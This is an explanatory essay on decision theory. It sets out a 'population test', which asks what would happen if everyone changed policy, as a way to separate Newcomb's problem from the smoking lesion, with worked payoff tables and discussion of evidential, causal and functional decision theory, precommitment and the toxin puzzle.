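# What if everyone chose differently? The population test for separating Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion

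## What are the two problems, and why do people answer them differently?

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of which option a rational person should choose. In each, a person can take a small, certain gain, but taking it is evidence that she will miss a much larger one, which her choice can no longer influence. Many people would turn down the small gain in Newcomb's problem but take it in the smoking lesion. The two problems look so alike that philosophers have doubted since at least 1978 whether one person can consistently give both answers. One attempt to defend giving both answers is to consider what would happen if everyone in the chooser's position chose the same way. If they all took one box, the boxes would be full, but if they all gave up smoking, the cancer rate would not change.

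### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published an article on it in 1969. This report uses the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A person stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take that box alone. She has already made her prediction and left. The person can now take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

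| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out several conditions that most statements of the problem leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The person has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, and she can change her mind. She cares only about the money she gets on this one occasion. Without these conditions the puzzle would go away. For example, if the game ran for many rounds, taking one box today could lead to a better prediction tomorrow, so nobody would need an unusual theory to recommend it.

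There is a simple argument for each answer, and each belongs to a general theory of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act on whose performance one would expect the best outcome. A person who follows it supposes that she has performed the act, asks how likely each outcome then is, and weights the payoffs accordingly. With a 99% accurate predictor the sums are:

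- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. She would do the same with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is right with the same probability *R* about one-boxers and two-boxers, she expects more money from one-boxing whenever *R* exceeds 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects are expected to be best. Let *q* be the probability the person assigns to the opaque box holding the million. The predictor has already left, so nothing she does now can change the box's contents, and *q* is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the box holds, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes. The predictor's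 accuracy doesn't affect this argument. Even if the prediction were certain to be right, a one-boxer who got the million would still have done better by taking the other box too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* credits this point to Howard Sobel.

Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), the classic account of the contrast, distinguishes an act's value, V, from its utility, U. V measures how welcome the news would be that one had performed the act. It uses conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the box is full *given* that I take only one. U measures how effective the act is in getting what one wants. It uses the probabilities of counterfactuals, such as the probability that the box *would* be full *if* I took only one. V and U usually agree, because an act is usually good news about the things it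 brings about. In Newcomb's problem they differ greatly.

The two theories also disagree about what counts as a possible state of the world, according to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Schwarz gives both theories the same formula, a sum of payoffs weighted by the probabilities of states, but EDT requires a state to be probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT requires it to be causally independent. "The predictor is right" qualifies as a state for EDT, since its probability is 99% either way, and using it yields expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. "The million is in the box" qualifies for CDT, and using it yields the extra $1,000 for two-boxing.

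Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people divide almost evenly on which answer it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, which the encyclopaedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Neal, writing fifty-seven years after Nozick, finds no consensus. He recommends taking both boxes in any version that one could stage with present technology.

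### The smoking lesion

The second problem, which goes back to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Nobody can observe or control whether they have the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to a person even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke? Reuben Stern calls a near-identical case "Big Tobacco's Dream" because the tobacco industry once hoped the real world was like this.

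To work out what EDT advises, we also need to know how common the lesion is and how many people smoke, but the problem as usually stated doesn't specify either. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 10,000 have the lesion, and that 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. The cancer rates are 99% and 1%, as above.

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total | Cancer rate |
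|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 1,800 (1,782 get cancer) | 800 (8 get cancer) | 2,600 (1,790 get cancer) | 68.8% |
| Abstainers | 200 (198 get cancer) | 7,200 (72 get cancer) | 7,400 (270 get cancer) | 3.65% |
| Everyone | 2,000 (1,980 get cancer) | 8,000 (80 get cancer) | 10,000 (2,060 get cancer) | 20.6% |

A smoker in this population is almost nineteen times as likely to get cancer as an abstainer, although smoking has no effect on anyone's health. Most smokers have the lesion and hardly any abstainers do, which accounts for the whole difference. Within each lesion column, smokers and abstainers get cancer at the same rate.

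Take a person who regards herself as a typical member of this population and has no further clue about her own arteries. If she follows EDT, she reasons from the cancer rates in the last column:

- Smoking: $1,000 + 0.3115 × $1,000,000 ≈ $312,500
- Abstaining: 0.9635 × $1,000,000 ≈ $963,500

She abstains. If she follows CDT, she puts her chance of cancer at 20.6% whether or not she smokes. Smoking is then worth $795,000 and abstaining $794,000, so she smokes. As in Newcomb's problem, the difference is the sure $1,000, and it would be the same for any other estimate of her chance of cancer.

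Schwarz, discussing Arif Ahmed's defence of EDT in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, observes that opinion is split on the original Newcomb problem, but almost everyone thinks it wrong to advise the person in the smoking lesion against smoking. To most people, it seems confused to give up a pleasure to avoid a bad omen when the omen does not cause what it foretells.

Some defenders of EDT reply that their theory, properly applied, does not give this advice. Their argument, known as the tickle defence, is that the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and a person can tell whether she has the urge. Once she has noticed it, lighting the cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. For example, someone who already knows that she has the lesion faces a 99% risk either way, so even by EDT's method smoking is worth $11,000 to her and abstaining $10,000.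 The reply depends on people knowing their own desires. Schwarz sees no reason why a rational person must know them. He constructs a case, with a gene in place of the lesion, in which someone lacks the gene but does not know it, and EDT advises her to abstain. His objection seems right for the thought experiment, since its author may stipulate what the person can find out about herself. The calculation above therefore uses the plain version of EDT.

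### Why the two problems seem to call for the same answer

Two things can go together without either causing the other, because some third factor produces both. Such a factor is a common cause. In the smoking lesion it is the lesion. In Newcomb's problem it is whatever there was about the person, before the prediction, that the predictor picked up on and that later led the person to choose as she did. Call it her disposition. With arrows for causal influence, the two problems look like this:

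- Newcomb's problem: choice ← disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box
- Smoking lesion: smoking ← lesion → cancer

Neither line has an arrow from what the person does to what she most wants. Newcomb's problem has one extra link, the prediction, but it too is in the past by the time she chooses.

The payoffs are also the same in both problems. The person gets $1,000,000 if the background process has gone in her favor, plus $1,000 if she chooses to take it. A follower of EDT therefore forgoes the $1,000 whenever doing so is evidence that raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points. Forgoing it raises that probability by 98 percentage points in Newcomb's problem (from 1% to 99%) and by about 65 in the lesion population (from 31.15% to 96.35%). A follower of CDT considers only whether forgoing the $1,000 would cause the million to be more likely. It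 wouldn't in either problem, so she takes the $1,000 in both.

This is why Gibbard and Harper held, as Yudkowsky and Soares report, that a rational person cannot consistently take one box and smoke. She must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain. The tickle defence can produce a version of EDT that smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that this version also takes both boxes.

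Yet many people want the forbidden combination of one-boxing and smoking. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky set out to find a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, a close relative of the smoking lesion, for reasons similar to human intuition. The combination appeals partly because of its results. One-boxers tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, while the person who refuses to smoke gives up $1,000 and is no safer for it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if each sort of person faced both problems many times, the sort who takes one box and smokes would win the most in total.

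Results, taken at face value, do not favour combining one-boxing with smoking. In the population of 10,000, abstainers end up about $651,000 better off than smokers on average. A one-boxer who cites the wealth of one-boxers as her reason has to explain why she ignores the health of abstainers. She will probably answer that the abstainers were lucky to have healthy arteries and that smoking would not have hurt them. A defender of two-boxing can likewise answer that the one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor saw in them and that taking the second box would not have hurt them. Many causal decision theorists leave the matter there, accepting that one-boxers end up richer but holding that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people.

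Following EDT in one problem and CDT in the other doesn't help either. Until someone can say what about a problem calls for one theory or the other, she has only restated her two preferences. She needs a difference between the predictor and the lesion that bears on what it is rational to do. Yudkowsky and Soares build their functional decision theory on one such difference, that the predictor models the person's decision and the lesion does not. The population test is meant to identify another, and stating it requires two further distinctions.

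An act is what a person does on one occasion, such as taking both boxes now. A policy is a rule or disposition that settles what she does whenever a situation arises, such as always taking one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises, because the disposition prompts a favourable prediction, but still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational.

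The other distinction is between observing what people do and changing it. An intervention sets something from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether each of the 10,000 people smoked or abstained, each half would contain about 1,000 people with the lesion and have a cancer rate of about 20.6%. The difference between 68.8% and 3.65% would vanish, because smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion. Similarly, forcing a single chooser in Newcomb's problem to take one box at the last moment would not change what the boxes contain. Intervening on acts therefore supports both smoking and two-boxing, so it fails to separate the problems. But one can also imagine intervening on a person's policy, the rule they choose by. The population test extends this to everyone facing a problem, comparing the outcomes that would follow if they all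 adopted a different policy.

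## What happens in each problem if everyone changes policy?

Suppose 10,000 people each face Newcomb's boxes once, half with a policy of one-boxing and half with a policy of two-boxing. The predictor examines each person separately and is right about 99% of the one-boxers and 99% of the two-boxers. She fills 4,950 boxes for the one-boxers and, by mistake, 50 for the two-boxers, so 5,000 boxes hold the million. The average player wins $500,500.

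Suppose a lecture persuades everyone to adopt the same policy before the predictor examines anyone. She fills 9,900 boxes if the policy is one-boxing and 100 if it is two-boxing.

| Policies in the population | Full boxes | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Half one-box, half two-box | 5,000 | $500,500 |
| Everyone one-boxes | 9,900 | $990,000 |
| Everyone two-boxes | 100 | $11,000 |

If all 10,000 players one-box, they give up a total of $10 million from the transparent boxes, but the opaque boxes hold $9.8 billion more than if everyone two-boxed.

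The same lecturer can visit the smoking lesion world, where 2,000 of the 10,000 inhabitants have the lesion, 2,600 smoke and 2,060 get cancer. If he persuades them all to abstain, 1,980 people with the lesion and 80 without it still get cancer. The total is still 2,060, as it would be if he persuaded them all to smoke.

| Policies in the population | Cancer cases | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 smoke, 7,400 abstain | 2,060 | $794,260 |
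| Everyone smokes | 2,060 | $795,000 |
| Everyone abstains | 2,060 | $794,000 |

If everyone abstained, each smoker would lose the $1,000 that smoking is worth to her, and nobody would be saved. As one participant in an early forum exchange said of a variant with an alien implant, exactly the same people would die. The population test therefore favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion, the combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational person could hold.

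### What the figures assume

Three assumptions went into these results:

- The change of policy comes before the prediction. Had the lecturer arrived after the predictor left, 5,000 boxes would have stayed full whatever he said.
- The predictor is as accurate about the new population as she was about the old one.
- The lecture leaves the lesion alone. It changes what people do about smoking and has no effect on their arteries.

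The second assumption depends on how accuracy is defined. Neal requires the predictor to be right with the same probability about people who take one box and people who take two. The philosopher Isaac Levi had read the problem as requiring only that most predictions be right overall, and on that reading the test has no definite answer. Suppose 99% of people one-box and the predictor fills every box. She is right 99% of the time but wrong about every two-boxer. If everyone switched to two-boxing and she kept filling every box, everyone would leave with $1,001,000, and the test would favour two-boxing. The figures in the first table depend on her being able to tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

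It is also odd to hold her accuracy at 99% when everyone chooses alike. Neal points out that her task would then be trivial, because she could get every prediction right by making the same one for everybody. But that would only widen the gap in average winnings, since she would fill all 10,000 boxes for a population of one-boxers and none for a population of two-boxers, giving averages of $1,000,000 and $1,000. Neal also stipulates that a proper Newcomb problem must have participants of both kinds, so neither uniform population would qualify by his definition. This doesn't undermine the test, which is about what a change of policy would lead to, even if the result is no longer a proper Newcomb problem.

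The assumption that a change of policy can alter the prediction but not the lesion comes from the stories themselves, although it may look rigged. The predictor bases her prediction on what she learns about the person, including how that person is disposed to choose. The lesion is there before the person has formed any policy about smoking, and nothing in the story lets the policy affect it.

### The test as a formula

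Let *U* be what a person gets, measured in dollars, *A* her act and *P* her policy. E(*U*) stands for the expected value of *U*. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, "do(*A* = *a*)" stands for an intervention that makes her perform act *a*. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use this notation to distinguish three ways of evaluating a choice. With nothing observed beforehand, they are:

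- Conditioning on the act, as EDT does: E(*U* | *A* = *a*)
- Intervening on the act, as CDT does: E(*U* | do(*A* = *a*))
- Intervening on the policy: E(*U* | do(*P* = *p*))

The third expression concerns a single person. The population test applies it to all *N* people who face the problem at once. The value of policy *p* is the average, over every person *i*, of

E(*U*ᵢ | do(*P*₁ = *p*, *P*₂ = *p*, …, *P*ₙ = *p*)), with *n* = *N*,

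and the test favours the policy with the highest value. In both examples one person's outcome is independent of everybody else's policy, so the average would come out the same if the lecturer changed people one at a time and recorded what happened to each.

Epidemiologists already use this kind of comparison. According to the glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, the size of a causal effect is the difference between two imaginary scenarios for a population, such as one where everyone is exposed to something and one where nobody is. Researchers need averages over groups because nobody can observe both outcomes in the same individual. An association is instead a comparison between the people who happened to be exposed and those who happened not to be.

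Association and effect can differ even when the exposure does have an effect. Suzuki (2025) gives an invented example in *Unraveling Causality*. Sixty per cent of a population is exposed, and the risk of disease is 39.0% among the exposed and 30.0% among the unexposed. If everyone were exposed, the risk would be 41.4% rather than 39.0%, because the people who were not exposed are more vulnerable to the exposure, and 45% of them would have fallen ill if exposed. If nobody were exposed, the risk would be 32.4%. The risk difference is 9 percentage points in both comparisons, but the risk ratio is 1.300 between the exposed and the unexposed, and 1.278 between everyone being exposed and nobody being exposed. In the smoking lesion, there is a strong association and no effect at all.

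What the population test adds to the epidemiologists' comparison is the choice of policies, instead of acts, as the thing to change. This makes no difference in the smoking lesion, where forcing people to abstain and persuading them to abstain have the same effect on their health, namely none. It makes a great difference in Newcomb's problem:

| | Conditioning on the act | Intervening on everyone's acts | Intervening on everyone's policies |
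|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Abstain | $963,500 | $794,000 | $794,000 |
| Smoke | $312,500 | $795,000 | $795,000 |

In the middle column, someone forces everyone's choice after the predictor has filled 5,000 boxes for the mixed population. MacDermott and colleagues say that an experimenter who assigns acts at random in this sort of experiment must do so from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. A predictor who foresaw it would fill the boxes to match, and the experiment would no longer measure the effect of the act alone.

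The last column agrees with the first on Newcomb's problem and with the second on the smoking lesion because a person's policy has a different causal role in each. In Newcomb's problem, the policy is the common cause, or at least the part of it that the predictor reads, so changing the policy changes both the choice and the prediction. In the smoking lesion, the policy comes after the common cause. The lesion makes people love smoking, and those people then tend to adopt a policy of smoking. Changing the policy breaks the link between the lesion and smoking but doesn't affect the link between the lesion and cancer.

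Yudkowsky and Soares retell a thought experiment that makes the same point with one person. A follower of CDT is offered two binding commitments, one to take only one box, made before the predictor makes a prediction, and one not to smoke, made before any cancer has spread. She would accept the first because it raises her chance of getting the million, and decline the second because it doesn't affect her chance of survival. So even by purely causal standards, the two problems differ in some way that matters to a choice. This doesn't settle whether she should one-box without the commitment.

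### Why the abstainers' low cancer rate would not last

The argument for abstaining depends on the 3.65% cancer rate among abstainers. That rate is low because only 200 of the 7,400 abstainers, or 2.7%, have the lesion. If *s* is the share of a group that has the lesion, the group's cancer rate is 0.01 + 0.98*s*, whether its members smoke or not. When everyone abstains, the 1,800 smokers with the lesion join the abstainers. The share *s* rises from 2.7% to 20%, and the cancer rate among abstainers rises from 3.65% to 20.6%.

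Nobody's health has changed. The old abstainers looked safe because of who was in the group, and newcomers bring their own risks with them.

In the mixed population, 99% of one-boxers find a full box. The figure stays at 99% when everyone one-boxes, because the predictor also examines those who switch and fills their boxes accordingly. Among abstainers, by contrast, the rate of good health falls when everyone abstains.

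This gives an objection to EDT. If everyone followed its advice to abstain, the correlation behind that advice would vanish. There would be no smokers left to compare with, and abstainers would have the same cancer rate as the whole population had before. A person who abstains because of the 3.65% figure is treating membership of a healthy group as a way to become healthy.

With Newcomb's problem in mind, the philosopher David Lewis made a related complaint, that EDT recommends managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but think he chose the wrong case, since other theories, including functional decision theory, share EDT's verdicts there. EDT would also pass the population test in Newcomb's problem, but its advice to abstain in the smoking lesion would fail.

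If a single smoker with the lesion gives up, her risk of cancer stays at 99%, while the rate among the other abstainers stays at 3.65%. The group's rate was therefore never a good guide to her risk, so the fact that one person's decision hardly affects the statistics doesn't answer the objection.

A better reply for a defender of EDT is that the plain version of the theory used the wrong frequency. Most of the 7,400 abstainers presumably never cared for smoking, so someone who weighs the evidence before deciding is not a random member of that group. She needs the cancer rate among people who decide as she does. Neal notes that a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ellery Eells supports this reply. Eells distinguished beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the person who is deciding, and held that only the latter matter to her decision.

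Suppose the lesion affects how much people like smoking but not which decision theory they follow. About 20% of the people who follow EDT have the lesion, and their cancer rate will be 20.6% whether they all smoke or all abstain. A follower of EDT who reasons this way, and doesn't treat her own tastes as further evidence, values smoking at $795,000 and abstaining at $794,000, so she smokes. This reply answers the objection to EDT because EDT no longer advises her to abstain.

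It may also weaken the case for one-boxing. Under Neal's conditions, nothing a participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the act she chooses. If that holds, one-boxers who decide as she does still have a 99% chance of a full box, and EDT still recommends one-boxing. But if she is sure that everyone who decides as she does takes one box, she can be confident that her box is full before she chooses, and her choice may add little evidence. Eells concluded that for rational people who know their own beliefs and desires, the act is no evidence about the prediction. Neal objects that this holds only if every participant is perfectly rational, which would breach his conditions. So a defender of EDT who wants to smoke and take one box must define the group of people who decide as she does narrowly enough to remove the correlation between smoking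 and cancer, but broadly enough to keep the correlation between one-boxing and the prediction.

Critics also reply that the appeal to people who decide as you do would cast doubt on good causal evidence. Suppose that everyone known to have jumped off a cliff was drunk, and that nearly all of them died. A sober follower of EDT is deciding whether to jump. None of those jumpers decided as she does, so by the same reasoning she could disregard their deaths, which would be absurd. She therefore has to explain why choosing for different reasons lets her disregard what happened to smokers but not what happened to jumpers.

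Followers of CDT can easily explain why jumping differs from smoking. Jumping causes death however a person came to jump, while smoking goes with cancer only because of how people came to smoke. The population test also separates the cases, since the high death rate among jumpers would persist if everyone jumped. The frequencies of the acts and deaths aren't enough to distinguish the cases, because the same frequencies can fit both causal stories.

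But a follower of EDT need not rely on those frequencies alone, because EDT uses the probabilities she would have after considering all her evidence. She knows plenty about falling that doesn't come from drunken jumpers, including that falls also kill sober people who slip. She also knows that among people with the lesion, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often, and she might know of a randomised trial, like the one Neal imagines, that found no difference in cancer rates. With such evidence, she can reasonably expect the jumpers' death rate, but not the smokers' cancer rate, to apply to her.

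The rejoinder is therefore effective against anyone who dismisses a correlation merely because the people behind it decided differently. It is less effective against someone with evidence about which correlations would persist if other people made the choice, or made it for other reasons. That evidence is very close to what a causal diagram records, so a critic may say that EDT now implicitly relies on causation. A defender can accept this, because EDT restricts how a person evaluates her acts but allows her to have beliefs about causes.

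## Does the change have to come before the prediction?

In Newcomb's problem, the change does have to come before the prediction. Suppose the lecturer reaches the 10,000 players only after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she had no sign that he was coming. If the players were all two-boxers when she examined them, 100 boxes hold the million. The lecturer persuades everyone to take one box, so 100 people get a million dollars and 9,900 get nothing. Average winnings fall from $11,000 to $10,000. If he had given the same lecture before the examination, the average would have risen to $990,000.

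Players who switch from one-boxing to two-boxing after the prediction gain $1,000 each. If all the players were one-boxers when the predictor examined them, 9,900 boxes are full, and a lecturer who then persuades everyone to take both boxes raises the average payout from $990,000 to $991,000. Anyone who switches to one-boxing after the examination loses exactly $1,000, whatever mixture of people the predictor examined.

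The predictor's lack of warning matters. If she had read the lecturer's timetable, she could have foreseen that her two-boxers would change their minds, and filled their boxes. But the late lecture still wouldn't have caused the boxes to be filled. If the lecturer unexpectedly fell ill that morning, the boxes would stay full, and nearly everyone in his audience would take both and collect $1,001,000.

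In the smoking lesion, the number of cancer cases would be the same whenever the lecturer came. He could speak to the inhabitants when they were children, before any of them had seen a cigarette, or when they were adults who already had lung cancer.

### How much of the change has to reach the predictor

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives a threshold for Newcomb's problem. He imagines a policy-maker who can impose one decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education, and wants to know which theory would leave people best off on average. This is very close to the population test, since a decision theory is a policy for making choices. In his model, followers of CDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the predictor is accurate enough.

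Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing. Imposing CDT gives each person an extra *x*, but it costs her *z* with additional probability Δ. CDT therefore does better if

Δ < *x*/*z*

and EDT does better if Δ is larger than that. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 the threshold is 0.001, or ten boxes in 10,000. If the change comes before the examination and the predictor is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98. If it comes after the prediction, Δ is zero.

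Because the threshold is so low, a change that comes too late for almost everyone can still pass the test. Suppose the predictor has examined 9,900 people when the lecturer arrives, and has 100 left. If everyone one-boxes, 98 more boxes will be full than if everyone two-boxes. Those boxes are worth $98 million, while the whole population gives up only $10 million from the transparent boxes. The average favours one-boxing, although 9,900 of the 10,000 people lose by it. (With only ten people left to examine, the extra boxes would be worth $9.8 million and two-boxing would win.) An average that combines people already examined with people not yet examined is therefore a poor guide for any one person, who needs to know whether the predictor has examined *her* yet.

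Sjölander's model also shows why timing is irrelevant to the smoking lesion. In that problem, a decision theory can affect how well people do only by making them smoke or abstain. He proves that in such cases, if people's beliefs are correct, a population of CDT followers does at least as well as one of EDT followers. In Newcomb's problem, a decision theory can also affect the outcome through the prediction, because the predictor may pick up signs of it in a person's eye movements, body language or neural activity. A change that comes after the prediction cannot affect it, so the problem then resembles the lesion.

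### Precommitment

Offering a follower of CDT the two binding commitments amounts to running the test on a single person. She accepts the commitment to one-box and refuses the commitment to abstain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares took this thought experiment from Yudkowsky's earlier paper, where he used it to answer a challenge from Nozick. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's problem and cases like the lesion could justify giving up the sure gain in one and taking it in the other. Yudkowsky argued that if even a causal theorist would commit herself in one problem and not in the other, the two problems must differ in structure.

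His original example was chewing gum rather than smoking, because readers know that cigarettes cause cancer. In his story, a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. A vow never to chew gum would therefore do harm, even though chewing is evidence of having the gene.

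Ordinary cause and effect explains both of the CDT follower's answers. Binding herself to one-box before the examination makes the predictor more likely to predict one-boxing. This raises her expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the commitment. She would refuse the commitment to abstain from smoking even if it were free, because it would only deprive her of a pleasure.

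Once the predictor has left, the same woman would pay almost $1,000 to get out of her commitment. Yudkowsky describes how a causal theorist can deny that this apparent change of mind is a real one. Both before and after the predictor leaves, she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. Committing early loses her the transparent box but also causes the predictor to fill the opaque one, whereas deciding late to take only the opaque box just loses her the transparent one.

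A commitment can also come early and still achieve nothing. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, an experimenter randomly assigns people one of two sodas. One causes an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream, and whoever drinks it will receive a million dollars after the study. The other causes a craving for vanilla and brings no million. Everyone then picks an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla get an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of the people who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. A person could commit to a flavour before drinking anything, and so before the common cause, but this wouldn't affect which soda she gets, because the experimenter assigns it without regard to her policy.

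EDT's advice in this case changes with time. When the ice cream arrives, chocolate has an expected value of $900,000 and vanilla $101,000, so a follower of EDT eats chocolate. Before she drinks the soda, though, committing to a flavor gives her no evidence about which soda she will get. Committing to vanilla is then worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate $500,000, so she would rather commit to vanilla. Yudkowsky tried this problem and Newcomb's problem on four friends. Three of them took one box, and all four settled on vanilla. The sample is tiny, but it shows that taking one box and choosing vanilla comes naturally to some people.

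### Burgess's two stages

Simon Burgess, whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite for the two commitments, divides Newcomb's problem at the point where the predictor has gained the information she will use (*The Newcomb problem*, 2004). In Burgess's view, a person can influence whether the million goes into the box until then, and should commit to one-boxing. After that, the person can't influence it, and the rational choice is to take both boxes. The dividing point comes a little before the predictor fills the boxes, since changing one's mind while she is counting out the money would also be too late.

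Burgess also rejects the expected-value calculations that seem to favour one-boxing at the later stage. The figures of $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two rest on evidence that a person would have only if she performed the act, so that evidence is hypothetical while she is deliberating. If she uses the evidence she actually has, she must assign the same probability of a full box to both acts, and two-boxing then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

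If the commitment is only a sincere intention, the person will carry it into the later stage, where by Burgess's own account she has good reason to drop it. Both she and the predictor may foresee this. A locked door or a penalty clause would solve the problem by making it impossible or costly to take the other box. Without such a constraint, it isn't clear that a person who accepts all of Burgess's reasoning can commit herself at all.

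### A reason for the policy, but not for the act

The main objection to using the population test as a guide to action is that a causal theorist can accept every result of the test and still take both boxes. The results give her a reason to *be* a one-boxer when the predictor examines her. By the time she chooses, her policy can no longer affect the prediction, and taking only one box will just cost her $1,000.

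The same gap between policy and act appears in a puzzle that involves no prediction. In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), an eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and the money would be in your account hours before you were due to drink.

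At midnight you have a very good reason to intend to drink the toxin. By the afternoon you are either rich or not, and drinking would only give you a day of pain. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with Newcomb's problem and concludes that in both you can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. If he is right, the population test cannot by itself show that one-boxing is rational. A population of people who firmly intended to drink, and did, would be far richer than one of people who never would, so the test would favour a policy of drinking, but that doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to drink once she has the money.

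The puzzle also shows how hard it is to benefit from such a reason. You know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, and it is difficult to intend to do something you expect to have no reason to do. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts for the sake of argument that an ideally rational person could bind her future self. She would then take one box like an automaton, carrying out her plan without weighing her options. Schwarz thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box, though a rational person might one-box because of an earlier decision.

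Yudkowsky tries to show that the timing doesn't matter by looking only at outcomes. The predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones, so people who decide in front of the boxes to take only one do just as well as people who committed themselves a week before. He asks why a rational person should then need to commit herself in advance. The causal theorist objects that only the early decision causes the box to be full, while the late decider receives what is already in it. Yudkowsky compares this with the excuse a follower of EDT might make for changing her mind about ice cream, that eating vanilla is worse news after the soda than before. Causal theorists dismiss that excuse because the payoffs are the same whenever she decides, and Yudkowsky thinks they must dismiss their own for the same reason.

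The comparison is uncomfortable for causal theorists, but I don't think it defeats them, because they have an independent reason to treat the excuses differently. They judge an act by what it brings about, so they count a change in what it can bring about as relevant, but not a change in what it indicates. The comparison doesn't refute that principle, and Yudkowsky says at this point in his paper that he has not yet made the case for judging purely by outcomes.

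### Does the decision itself come before the prediction?

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal theorists should take one box for causal reasons. He had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality had come to sound self-pitying to him. His argument separates the act of taking a box from the decision behind it, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. Eells had also separated them, but he took the predictor to be reading some earlier factor that influences the decision. Spohn takes her to be reading the decision:

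- Eells: act ← decision ← earlier factor → prediction
- Spohn: act ← decision → prediction

On Eells's diagram, a person who knows her own decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. On Spohn's diagram, the prediction is one of the effects of her decision, and this involves no backward causation. Under CDT, she should choose by effects, and deciding to take one box has much better effects than deciding to take two.

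Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he advises a person with the desire to smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he holds that a rational person should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. The population test gives the same results, since ridding everyone of the desire would prevent cancer in the second case but not in the first.

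Spohn's diagram fits the toxin puzzle well, because the billionaire asks for a decision by midnight. Spohn says that someone who has really decided to drink also refuses to reopen the question, and the next day she empties the glass. The diagram fits Newcomb's problem less well, because a person may first hear of the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn answers that she may have been "committed to one-box all along" and only discovers this by deliberating. He suggests that commitments can be like the many beliefs people hold without ever having thought about them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

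Neal disputes this part. He says it is common sense that a person can reconsider a view she already held and reach a quite different conclusion. He considers it essential that participants can think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier thinking might influence the prediction, and EDT and CDT might then no longer disagree.

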